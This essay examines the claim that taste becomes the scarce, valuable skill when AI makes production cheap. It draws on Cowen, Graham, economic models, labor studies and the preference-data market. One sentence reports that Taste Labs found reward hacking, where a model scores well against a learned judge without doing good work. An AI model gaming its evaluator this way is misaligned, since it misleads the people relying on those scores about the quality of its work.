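# Taste as the Scarce Input When AI Makes Production Cheap

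## What the claim says and who makes it

Generative AI systems turn a short instruction into text, software, images or a working design, in minutes and for little money. Until recently, that work filled most of a writer's, programmer's or designer's day, and employers paid for the ability to do it. Economists, investors and technology executives disagree about what will stay valuable once machines do this work. One popular answer, especially in Silicon Valley since early 2026, is taste, meaning the ability to choose what is worth making and to recognize which results are good, often without a stated rule. Production means turning a chosen aim into a finished text, program, image, proof or product.

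*The rise of Taste*, from the newsletter Sunday Letters from Sam, argues that the cost of capability is falling fast, so what people choose to do now matters more than whether they can do it. Sam writes that coding skills that were rare thirty years ago are "more or less free now", while a designer who makes better choices still ends up with better products.

That argument combines three claims: production gets cheap, taste does not, and people with taste therefore earn more. Hardly anyone disputes the first, but the other two don't follow from it. The systems that write the code might also learn to judge it, which would make taste cheap too. A note on the weblog thesephist gives one reason to doubt this, which is that a model can absorb only so much taste from a limited dataset, and people at the top of any craft are tastemakers more than skilled workers.

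Even if machines never learn taste, it could be so common among people, or so easy to pick up, that nobody pays extra for it. The Star's *Is taste the one thing AI can't replace?* (2026) describes a course that teaches technology workers to design with AI, and quotes an estimate that someone could acquire better taste in a year by watching every Wes Anderson film, spending an hour a day on Pinterest and working on their personal style. If that is roughly right, the premium for taste should not last long.

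### Three meanings of taste, and curation

Matt Slotnick, cofounder of Poggio, complained that "the taste thing works because it's nebulous" in a post that appears in Business Insider's *Is taste a 'new core skill'?* (2026). He has a point, because people use "taste" for at least three abilities and seldom say which one they mean.

In *The Future of Taste*, Drago defines taste as "an opinionated vision for what something should be," together with the judgment and conviction to pick new directions that have no obvious record of success. Taste in this sense guides the choice of what to make, before there is any work to look at, so it is closer to forecasting than to appreciation.

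People recognize quality once they have results to compare. A Google engineer in the Business Insider article made this point, writing that AI will make anything but that it takes human taste to decide whether the result is worth keeping. The main example for this version of the claim is Rick Rubin, the record producer who cofounded Def Jam. In an interview that recirculated in February 2026, Rubin tells Anderson Cooper that he has "no technical ability" in music. When Cooper asks what people pay him for, Rubin says it is his confidence in his taste.

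Taste also includes knowing when to stop or what to leave out, which Paul Graham (2002) emphasized in *Taste for Makers*. Graham, an essayist and investor who cofounded the startup funder Y Combinator, argued that good design is simple, that beauty should rest on a few carefully chosen structural elements, and that ornament is a fault when it hides weak form. He also wrote that it takes confidence to throw work away. He found it strange that anyone had to defend simplicity, since ornate things are more work. With AI, an extra feature or page takes almost no work, so a maker who lacks restraint has less to hold them back than in 2002.

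A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Many good editors know what to cut from a manuscript but have no book of their own in mind, and a critic may rank finished films reliably without knowing which film a studio should make next. So an experiment in which people pick the best of ten AI outputs measures whether they recognize quality, but gives little evidence about whether they would have thought to ask for the right thing.

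Curation, which is often confused with taste, means selecting for other people. A curator needs to recognize quality, but by someone else's standard. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gives an example in Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Strange Loop. He asked an AI system which concerts in New York he might like that night. It ranked the David Murray Quartet at the Village Vanguard first and *La traviata* at the Metropolitan Opera second, and Cowen agreed with both placings. The system could do this without being a good judge of jazz, but it needed information about what Cowen likes, which he has shared in decades of books, blog posts and podcasts.

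Curation also involves neither making things nor deciding what ought to exist. In *The system can generate options. It cannot supply ownership*, Belshaw takes up the writer Raj Nandan Sharma's distinction between "passive selection" and active shaping. In passive selection, AI produces many options and a human picks one at the end. Belshaw thinks some versions of the taste argument implicitly limit people to that narrow role.

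### What Tyler Cowen has said

People often name Tyler Cowen as a source of the taste claim, but his own statements over the years have fairly consistently emphasized something other than taste. One example of the attribution is You On AI Field Guide's *Tyler Cowen*, which summarizes his 2013 book *Average Is Over* as a forecast that the labor market will favor workers who provide "judgment, taste, and domain expertise".

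He may come closest to discussing taste in that 2013 book. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he lists people who add value to computers, including those who understand which shape and color make an iPhone attractive in a given market. This is the ability to recognize quality as customers see it, but he lists it alongside analytic skill and a sense of which internet ads connect with viewers, and gives it no special place.

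In 2022 Cowen explained one of his favorite maxims, "Context is that which is scarce," in a post of that title on his blog, Marginal Revolution. Context here is the background knowledge that lets a person see why something matters. He quoted a correspondent at a successful company who trains about five new hires every two weeks. The hires have fancy degrees and very high salaries, but none of them learns all the important things in under a month. Cowen also wrote that if you dismiss a critically acclaimed work of art that you cannot fathom, the critics are probably right and you probably lack the context to appreciate it. He advised judging candidates for leadership, or for jobs that demand synthesis, by how well they can build up context across many fields.

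This post is the best source for citing Cowen in support of the claim about taste. It suggests that people learn to recognize quality through long exposure, which most people have not had. But Cowen does not mention AI in it or make any prediction about pay, so readers have to make those connections themselves.

AI entered the discussion in 2023, when Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, asked Cowen what would matter more and less for public intellectuals in five years. Cowen answered that "sheer writing" would matter less, as would regurgitating information with a bit of analysis. Charisma would matter more, along with "originality, or pretense to originality", extraversion, flair, and a willingness to engage with one's own celebrity. Schneider then read out a remark by the radio host Ira Glass that beginners in creative work have good taste long before they have the skill to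 satisfy it, and suggested that AI might close the gap and bring more geniuses forward. Cowen replied, "It's not unreasonable, but I'm not sure." He then talked about eighteenth-century families with pianos and the chance that AI ends up like an iPad, something that keeps people busy.

A Bloomberg column by Tyler Cowen, quoted in the forum post *Practicing my handwriting in 1439*, similarly predicts that knowing how to write well will be a less valuable skill within five years, because AI can improve almost any text. In Every's *Economist Tyler Cowen Thinks ChatGPT Will Change Your Job* (February 2024), he said that language models can help people find ideas but can't carry them out, so the economy will reward "some kind of hyped-up executive function", in addition to the charisma he had cited earlier.

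He gave a different list in 2025 on How I Write, David Perell's podcast about writing. The episode notes, *The Most Practical Conversation on AI Writing*, list a segment on secrets followed by one on why social networks matter more. The blogger Nico Appel quotes the argument that secrets gain value because AI systems have only public information, while humans also know things that are not public. A person's network of other people "could be 50x more valuable", and travel and meetings gain value with it. The 50x figure is obviously not an estimate, but he clearly expects these things to gain value, and they concern access to people and information rather than judging what is good.

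The Strange Loop interview of 2026 is where the confusion is easiest to see. Joel Hellermark, the founder of the AI company Sana, asked what happens to people when intelligence is abundant. Cowen said that initiative will matter much more and that having gone to a good school, or knowing a lot, will count for little. He named "intuition, charm, charisma, initiative", and a synthetic form of knowledge: seeing in the mind's eye how a group of AI systems might fit together, and then how to raise the money for the venture. The summary that Sana published with the episode has a different list, in which "initiative, charisma, taste, and judgment" may become more valuable. The last two words are Sana's. Cowen uses the word taste later on, when Hellermark jokes that Americans have none, and then he is talking about buildings and music. (Americans lost it for exteriors after the Second World War,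 he thinks, but may have better taste in music than Europeans.)

His other appearances that year fit the same pattern. On EconTalk in February, he called teaching people to ask better questions "an unending task" (Hoover Institution, 2026). Asking better questions is close to choosing what to make, though he added that people can learn it with AI's help. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reported that he told a conference in May that charisma and looks will matter more and that "the egghead class" will fall in status. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) again emphasized charisma, distinctive looks and face-to-face contact, but did not claim that taste gains value. He has also discussed aesthetics at length. The notes to Athenaeum Review's *Aesthetics*, a podcast conversation with him, list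 topics such as whether critics can reach consensus and what to make of AI-generated pictures, but nothing on taste as a skill that will pay more.

An explicit statement by Cowen that taste will gain value is hard to find. "Intuition" and "synthetic knowledge" arguably overlap with taste, which is probably how the attribution started, but it is still a stretch. Someone with enormous initiative and charm but dreadful taste would do very well by Cowen's list. He also expects AI to produce beautiful pictures within about ten years, which is hard to square with a belief that taste is the human skill safe from AI.

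### The posts of early 2026

The people who made the claim outright were mostly technology executives and investors, and most of them made it on X within a few weeks of each other. Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, made it early, writing in January 2026 that taste would be that year's "engineering differentiator".

Graham followed on Saturday, February 14, writing that once everybody can make anything, "the big differentiator is what you choose to make", and linking to his 2002 essay. Knecht agreed, replying that building is now easy and the hard part is "knowing what to build, and what not to". For both of them, taste in 2026 was mainly choosing what to make. Knecht also included restraint, in the sense of deciding which products not to build.

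Two days after Graham's post, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, posted "Taste is a new core skill" without defining taste. His was the post people went on to quote and mock, perhaps because it fits any of the three meanings. It also makes the boldest claim about work of any of the posts, since employers would want a core skill from nearly everyone.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a much narrower claim. In a late February post, he encouraged people without a technical background to apply for research recruiting jobs at the company. The best research teams, he wrote, come from "context, taste and a real feel for where the field is headed next". This is close to what researchers call research taste, skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, except that Altman wanted recruiters who could spot it in others. *Have good taste?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026),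 an article in Fortune, presented the post as a hint about which workers will keep their jobs, although Altman was describing only one job at OpenAI.

By March, Kyle Chayka of the New Yorker considered the word as much of a tech-world cliché as "disruption" had been in the 2010s. The opening of his article, available as RealClearBooks' *Why Tech Bros Are Now Obsessed with Taste* (2026), cites Koen Bok, a founder of the AI design tool Framer, who said on a podcast that "great taste" will create the best new products. In his newsletter post *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, Chayka recalls noticing the obsession in posts, podcast clips and "entrepreneurial exhortations". Altman, Brockman and Bok may be right, but they sell the tools that make production cheap, and it helps their business if customers believe that the valuable part of the job will stay with them.

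Graham is the only one of the group with a worked-out view. His 2002 essay argued that taste is objective, though Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in Fortune that it claimed the opposite. Graham wrote that calling taste mere personal preference is a good way to prevent disputes, but "it's not true". If taste were only preference, he argued, everyone's taste would already be perfect, and a designer could never get better at designing. But designers do get better, and when they look back, they find that their old tastes were worse and not just different. He still held this view in February 2026, when he described taste as "being honest with yourself" and getting past the attitude of "I like what I like".

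The argument is decent but doesn't fully establish his conclusion. A designer who feels that her taste has improved may have moved closer to the truth about design or only closer to what other designers admire, and she might not be able to tell which. The difference may not matter much for the claim about pay, because an employer will pay for better taste as long as customers share the standard, wherever it comes from. But the claim would fail if the view that Fortune attributed to Graham were literally true, because if nobody's taste is better than anyone else's, there is nothing to pay extra for.

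Near the end of the essay, Graham gives a recipe for great work: "very exacting taste, plus the ability to gratify it." In 2002 a maker had to supply both. The 2026 argument is that AI now supplies the ability, so people only have to supply the taste. But Graham also wrote that disliking ugliness is not enough, and that you have to understand a field well before you can tell what needs fixing. The designers and painters in his essay got that understanding by making things and redoing the ones that came out wrong.

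## The case that taste gains value when production is cheap

Graham's recipe combines taste with the ability to gratify it, and neither is much use alone. Economists call such inputs complements. When one gets cheaper, people use more of it and want more of the other. A substitute for the cheaper input loses value, because the cheaper input can replace it. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), by University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, gives examples of both from photography. As computers made arithmetic cheap, demand rose for its complements, the hardware and software in digital cameras, and fell for a substitute, film chemicals.

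The argument that taste gains value depends on taste being a complement to production, so that it becomes more valuable as production gets cheaper. It also depends on taste being a bottleneck, the step that limits total output once the other steps are fast. Suppose a designer spends nine hours drawing a poster and one hour deciding what it should show and which version to keep. If AI cuts the drawing to six minutes, she can make about nine posters in the time one used to take. Eliminating the remaining six minutes of drawing would then raise her output by only 10%, while halving the hour of deciding would raise it by more than 80%.

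Even so, if taste like hers is common, most of the gains will go to whoever buys posters.

### Attention and judgment

Herbert Simon described a similar bottleneck in a 1971 essay quoted by the weblog Conversable Economist (2015). Just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, he wrote, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon thought that recipients bear most of the cost of information, and he suggested that his friends work out what the New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

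Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes another of Simon's examples, a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever there was a lot of world news. The office bought much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and the staff could read the extra output. An editor who receives ten times as many manuscripts because of AI has the same problem.

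But Simon's argument is about attention, which everybody has, and it doesn't show that good judges of quality will earn more. His remedy could even be a machine, since he wrote that a computer can reduce the load on people if it takes in more information than it puts out. Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, came closer to describing taste. He broke attention into steps that include interpreting what one sees, choosing a response and learning from the result, and he argued that all of them depend on memory, which is similar to Cowen's later point about context.

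Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which means working out how much each possible outcome is worth. A doctor can use a scan and a good algorithm to predict that a tumor is probably benign, but someone still has to weigh the risk of leaving it against the harm of surgery. They argued in *Rise of AI will raise importance of good human judgment* (2017) that cheaper prediction would create more demand for decisions, and so more opportunities for people to use judgment.

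Their technical papers make a more limited claim. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) concludes that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgment and lowers it for others. Gans explained why in slides for the Technology Policy Institute (2017). A person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Without a good prediction, she chooses the safe action, so judgment is useful only when it reveals a hidden opportunity in the risky one. A good prediction makes the risky action the default in more cases, and judgment is then useful when it reveals a hidden drawback. For taste, this suggests that cheap AI helps an editor who can say what is wrong with a promising draft more than one who finds merit in an unpromising one.

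*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019) adds that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. In complex settings, how better prediction affects the importance of judgment depends a lot on whether it lets a firm automate the whole decision.

Knowing what to build has its closest formal counterpart in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. In each round of their model, a worker spots a way to improve the work with probability γ, which they call opportunity judgment. Each improvement is worth M after subtracting the cost of the effort, and the process ends the first time the worker spots nothing. The expected value of the whole process is

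V = γM / (1 − γ).

A worker with γ = 0.5 therefore expects to produce M, and a worker with γ = 0.9 expects to produce 9M. If a tool raises M from 1 to 2, the first worker's expected output rises from 1 to 2 and the second's from 9 to 18, so the gap between them doubles. This is why the paper finds that opportunity judgment always complements such tools. This finding doesn't contradict Gans's slides, where the hidden opportunity lies in an option already under consideration. Knowing which action to take in a given situation (payoff judgment) complements a tool only if the tool doesn't reduce people's own effort too much.

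The result depends on the tool not changing γ, but the paper acknowledges that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgment. The paper also predicts that inequality will fall at first, as tools replace the skills of the best producers, and rise later, when differences in judgment start to dominate. Studies so far often find that AI narrows gaps between workers within a firm, which is consistent with the first stage but is not evidence that the second will follow.

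### When one weak step spoils the product

Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model gives another reason to expect high returns to the steps that machines don't do. Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the model is named after the part that failed in the Challenger disaster, in which one faulty O-ring, a rubber seal, destroyed a space shuttle. If every step has to go well for the product to have value, the qualities of the steps multiply instead of adding up.

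Suppose a report takes five steps, each scored from 0 to 1, and its quality is the product of the scores. If four steps score 0.7, raising the fifth by 0.1 adds 0.024 to the report's quality. If machines lift those four steps to 0.95, the same improvement adds 0.081, more than three times as much. Better machines therefore make the fifth step more valuable, as long as a human still does it.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when a machine takes over one task, workers can spend more of their fixed time on the others and do them better, so labor income can rise. They also argue that common estimates of how many jobs AI threatens, which average the risk over separate tasks, overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another. Cowen quoted the paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) as further support for his view that labor's share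 of income is unlikely to collapse. So he seems to accept the bottleneck argument, though he has not named taste as the bottleneck.

The scarce input could easily be something other than taste. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* compares accountants with bookkeeping and accounting clerks. US government forecasters expect the number of accountants to grow by 5% through 2034 and the number of clerks to fall by 6%. An accountant uses judgment to interpret tax law for a particular client, but she also signs the audit and carries the legal risk, which someone with superb judgment but no license can't do.

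Demirer, Horton and colleagues find that a firm may automate a step even though people do it better, if it has already automated the steps on either side. An editor who picks drafts slightly better than the software does might lose the work because stopping to wait for her is a nuisance.

### Choosing among many drafts

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much a good judge might gain from cheap drafts. Suppose draft quality is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge rates n drafts and keeps the one with the highest rating. Selection accuracy, r, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and true quality, from 0 for pure chance to 1 for a perfect judge.

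If r is 1, the judge always picks the best draft, so the expected quality of the chosen draft is the expected maximum of n draws. With a less accurate judge, it is r times that maximum, because a draft that looks two standard deviations above average is, on average, only 2r standard deviations above it.

| Drafts | Expected maximum | Chosen draft, r = 0.3 | Chosen draft, r = 0.6 | Gain from the better judge |
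|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

Doubling the judge's accuracy from 0.3 to 0.6 hardly matters with two drafts, but with a hundred it raises the expected quality of the chosen draft by 0.75 standard deviations, from better than about 77% of all drafts to better than about 93%. Someone with ten drafts and an accuracy of 0.6 does nearly as well as someone with a thousand and an accuracy of 0.3. This is probably the best quantitative argument that taste gains value as production gets cheaper.

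But the gain grows more slowly as drafts are added. Going from 2 drafts to 10 adds 0.29, the next 90 drafts add another 0.29, and the 900 after that add only 0.22. A human judge also has limited attention, as Simon pointed out, and reading a thousand drafts at a minute each takes almost 17 hours.

The example assumes that the drafts stay equally varied as AI improves. If a better model's drafts are all good in much the same way, the standard deviation shrinks, and so does the value of choosing among them. At a standard deviation of 0.5, every gain in the table halves. The formula also applies equally to any judge, including another AI system, and it covers only the ability to recognize quality.

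### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Bank tellers are the usual historical example of workers who did well after a machine took over their main task. Cash machines arrived in the United States in the 1970s, yet the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. An ATM Marketplace article gives the explanation of the economist James Bessen, who collected data on the period from scattered sources. An average urban branch had needed 20 tellers. Cash machines reduced that number, so branches became cheaper to run and demand for tellers rose.

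According to Fortune (2026), branches also spent less time processing transactions and more time managing customer relationships, and banks hired more loan officers and personal bankers. This is a strong precedent for the taste claim, because the machine took over the routine work and people moved to work that needed judgment.

It stopped working around 2010, when mobile banking spread. In 2007, 36% of customers called the branch their main way of banking, and by 2025 only 9% did. Teller employment also fell, which Oks (2026) attributes to the iPhone in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. Phones removed the reason to visit the branch, where cash machines had automated a single task.

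Something similar could happen to people who choose among drafts. An art director is a bottleneck as long as companies commission advertisements roughly as they do now. If a small business asks an AI system for an advertisement and runs the first one it gets, the art director loses the work, even though no machine has matched her judgment.

### How cheap is production?

All of this assumes that AI can already make finished things cheaply. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests that on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the professional's. A project counted as automated if a reasonable client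 would accept the AI's version as at least as good. Because the brief fixes the aim, the index measures production but not the choice of what to make. It also excludes projects that require teamwork or talking with the client.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 20.8%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Production in this market became far more automated in those thirteen months, but the best model still fails on more than half of the projects.

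AI production isn't always cheap either. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* allowed the earlier Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project and reported a success rate of 15.8%. If every attempt had used the whole budget, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average human price. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would mean about $360 per success. These are maximum figures, since many attempts use less than the full budget, but they exclude the cost of a person to check the work.

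That checking has become harder. Many of the failures in 2025 took no taste to spot. Files were corrupted in 17.6% of deliverables, and other failures included eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes. In the Center for AI Safety's later examples, Fable 5's engagement ring design looks good at first, but examining the prongs reveals problems. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file would see that the actual model was crude.

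The value of taste also depends on the success rate. A client can reject everything and lose little when 2.5% of deliverables are acceptable, and can accept everything unseen when 99% are. At 41%, rejecting everything wastes a lot of good work and accepting everything lets in even more bad work, so a person who can tell the two apart is worth a lot. If the index keeps rising, this particular advantage should fade.

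Drafts are now cheap to produce, but finished professional work often still isn't. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, gave models its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average. A month later, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

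### Evidence from workplaces

For about six months, there seemed to be direct proof that AI raises the value of judgment. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student in economics, posted a paper on an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. It also claimed that the scientists who were best at judging the AI's suggestions gained the most, so people cited it as evidence that AI makes taste more valuable.

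MIT disavowed the paper on May 16, 2025, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the veracity of the research. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper thanked, said that nobody should rely on its findings, which include the claim about taste, in academic or public discussion.

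Autor's own research is a better guide, though it covers 1977 to 2018, before generative AI. According to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, when occupations lost routine tasks, pay rose where those tasks had only supported the main work, because people could specialize, and fell where the lost task was what had made the occupation special. By this logic, AI drafting should help a creative director, for whom drafts are a supporting task, and hurt a copywriter whose main job was to write them, even one with excellent taste, because clients were mostly paying for the copy.

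The largest recent study of this kind of work casts some doubt on the claim that taste gains value. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release in the job categories most exposed to language models. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved toward cheaper workers.

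These signals mix taste with production skill, so taste could have gained value while production skill lost more. Clients also have reason to trust profiles less now that AI can polish them. Still, if clients were competing for people with good judgment, past clients' ratings would probably count for more, and these figures show no sign of that.

Other evidence from freelance work is weaker. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, relays a Guardian report that listings for people to clean up AI output have risen steeply, but freelancers say that clients offer little for the work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets for AI-related projects. Those projects also take more hours, so the budgets don't show that anyone earns more per hour. Both companies also have an interest in the result.

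Cheap production might also make taste scarcer by interfering with how people acquire it. Fourie argues in *Writing Is Not Thinking* that writing produces a manuscript and also develops the author's future judgment. AI lets an author test more versions of an argument, but an author who lets AI make the first attempt to put a problem into words may end up with a better text and be a worse judge of it. If that is right, people who learned their craft before AI could earn more for a while, because fewer newcomers would learn to judge as well as they do. Some new users who find production easy would also never develop the taste that is supposed to make them valuable.

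## The case that AI will acquire taste too

People with good taste may also have to compete with machines that have it. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, wrote in a viral essay in February 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex showed "something that felt, for the first time, like judgment. Like taste". In a later post, he saw no reason why taste should be uniquely human: "If an AI can train on it, it can learn it."

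A lot then depends on the training data, which differs between producing good work, judging it and choosing the aim. The internet holds millions of finished texts and designs, and companies can pay people to record which ones they prefer. There is far less data on whether a product nobody has made would be worth making.

Shrivu Shankar, who works in software, thinks taste is valuable now but won't stay that way. In *Taste Is Not a Moat*, he compares it to alpha, the finance term for returns above the market's, which shrink as other investors copy the strategy. A person's taste is likewise valuable only to the extent that it exceeds what AI does by default, and those defaults improve every few months. Shankar used to design software systems and leave the coding to AI, but the models increasingly handle the design too. He advises getting your taste into a system quickly, for instance by having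 AI ask which of two options you prefer, and why, for 10 to 15 rounds, and then write a one-page summary to use in later work. That advantage also fades, because people imitate work that succeeds and the next models train on the imitations.

Philip Su (2026), in *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, predicts that taste will lose its value as prompt engineering, the skill of wording instructions to AI, did. Journalists had called prompt engineering the profession of the future two years earlier, but models then became good enough to follow clumsy instructions. He also complains that some people use "taste" to mean whatever AI can't do yet, so nothing a machine does could ever count. He grants that anyone with Steve Jobs's taste will do extremely well, but says that every product manager he has worked with who dressed like Jobs wrongly believed they were his equal.

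The comparison with prompting isn't decisive, because prompting made up for a weakness in the models, while someone has to decide what a product is for no matter how good the models get. Su's remark about product managers matters more for jobs, because a model that judges better than most professionals could take over most of the judging even if it never matched the best of them.

### How a model learns to rank

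AI companies teach models what people like using preference data, which records the outputs people judged better. Catanzaro (2026) explains the basic method in *Kill the Slop*. People compare pairs of outputs, and researchers use their choices to train a second model, called the reward model, to score outputs. They then adjust the original model so its outputs score higher.

In the usual version, if outputs A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

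P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If two designs have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring design's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Nobody has to state a rule for what makes a design good, so this method can work even though taste is hard to put into words.

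The reward model learns to judge, and the original model learns to produce what the reward model scores highly. Neither learns from this whether the poem or website was worth asking for, because both outputs in a pair usually answer the same request.

A reward model also reflects the taste of whoever made the comparisons. Catanzaro, an investor at Amplify Partners, has heard from several teams at companies like Runway, Figma and Adobe that large amounts of preference data from general users made their models better at pleasing those users but worse in expert evaluations.

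So a market in expert taste now exists. Amplify co-led an $18.5 million seed round for Taste Labs, which sells preference data, scoring guides and test environments to AI labs. Starting with design, the company vets a first group of people for aesthetic judgment and lets them nominate others. It had a team of 20 when it launched in June 2026 and was already working with frontier labs, according to AI Engineer's *Taste Labs*. Its competitor Traverse offers data that lets models "acquire taste", according to *Data Research for the Non-Verifiable*. Surge, a larger supplier, has poets compare AI-generated poems, according to Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI 'good enough' taste*. On the hiring platform Contra, leading designers, writers and video editors can earn about $50 to $250 an hour for such work.

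These rates are some of the most direct evidence that employers pay for taste itself. But the experts may be training a substitute for themselves. A designer who picks the better of two layouts for a client has to do it again for the next client, while an AI company can reuse her choices in every copy of its model.

One objection is that good preference data will always be scarce. Money probably won't limit the supply. If an expert earns $100 an hour and compares 20 pairs an hour, 100,000 comparisons cost $500,000, which is little for a large AI company. But few people are at the top of a craft, and their standards change. Ben Blumenrose, a designer and investor interviewed by Fast Company, expects human designers to respond with odd, elaborate choices that AI wouldn't make. Someone could then train a model on those choices too, which is roughly the cycle Shankar describes.

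The sellers disagree about whether models will acquire taste. Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, calls it "inevitable" that they will have it very soon. Contra's Ben Huffman says they will never make anything truly tasteful and new, because "they just don't have a pulse". In research on agents that rebuild web pages to match a brand, Taste Labs has run into reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing good work. A model trained against a learned judge may fool it easily, even if the judge does well on ordinary designs.

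### What a human adds to an AI judge

In the earlier example of choosing among 100 drafts, a human expert with an accuracy of 0.6 adds 1.50 standard deviations of quality over random choice. If an AI judge became as accurate, it would also add 1.50, and the human would then contribute only the quality she could add beyond the AI's choice.

If the two make independent errors, averaging their ratings cancels out some of the error. The accuracy of the average is

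√(2r² / (1 + r²)) = √(0.72 / 1.36) ≈ 0.73,

and the expected quality of the chosen draft rises to 1.82. The human therefore adds 0.32. If her errors are the same as the AI's, she adds nothing.

| AI judge | Quality without the human | Quality with her | She adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random choice | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Accuracy 0.6, independent errors | 1.50 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy 0.6, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
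| Accuracy 0.6, same errors | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Accuracy 0.8, independent errors | 2.01 | 2.10 | 0.09 |

The last row assumes the best possible weighting of the two ratings. Even if the critic's errors are independent of the AI's, her contribution falls by almost four-fifths once an equally good AI judge is available. A critic who makes different mistakes from the AI is then worth more than an equally accurate critic who has come to see things as the AI does.

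Adding more AI judges may help less than one would expect. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, because their errors were correlated. If the same were true of judging drafts, with every judge at 0.6, adding a human with independent errors to a panel of nine would add about 0.16, compared with only 0.02 if the nine were independent. But Kohli tested whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, which is very different from judging taste, and human critics share many errors with the books the models trained on.

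### Cowen on chess and beauty

This happened earlier in chess. In *Average Is Over*, Cowen discussed freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers during the game. Teams of humans and programs could then beat the best programs playing alone, and Cowen saw them as a model for future work. The human didn't have to be a grandmaster but had to know when to trust which program. As the programs improved, that judgment added less and less. No single match marks the change, but by the late 2010s a human who overruled a top program usually made the move worse.

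Chess may be a poor guide to taste, because a chess program finds out who won each game and can improve by playing against itself, while a model that writes novels gets no equivalent feedback. Still, Cowen told Sana that within minutes of getting early access to GPT-4, he thought back to the history of chess and decided to make changes. He has since moved two thirds of his effort from writing to podcasts, talks and mentoring, and he expects AI to match the quality of his columns within about a year, if an unreleased model can't already.

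In the same interview he praised AI's judgment of art as well as its choice of concerts for him. When he uploaded Vermeer's *The Art of Painting* and asked what made it beautiful and first-rate, he thought the answer was the best he could have got "from any source, human or machine". He said AI images are not yet beautiful in the way a Vermeer is. But within ten years, and maybe much sooner, he expects AI to make visual art that most honest observers will call beautiful, and probably music too.

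These are one man's impressions, though he is clearly interested in art. Explaining a famous Vermeer is also easier than spotting a good painter nobody knows, since critics have been writing about Vermeer for more than a century. When Hellermark asked about ideas, Cowen said AI gives him plenty of new facts, but he didn't know whether it had presented any new ideas.

### Stories that readers enjoy

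Whether AI writing pleases readers is easier to test. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that preference training leads models to make kitsch, work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. They took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o reduce each to a premise, then write a new story from the premise alone. In the main study, 101 readers compared the stories without knowing who or what had written them. Readers judged the AI story kitschier in 59.5% of ratings and more enjoyable in 67%.

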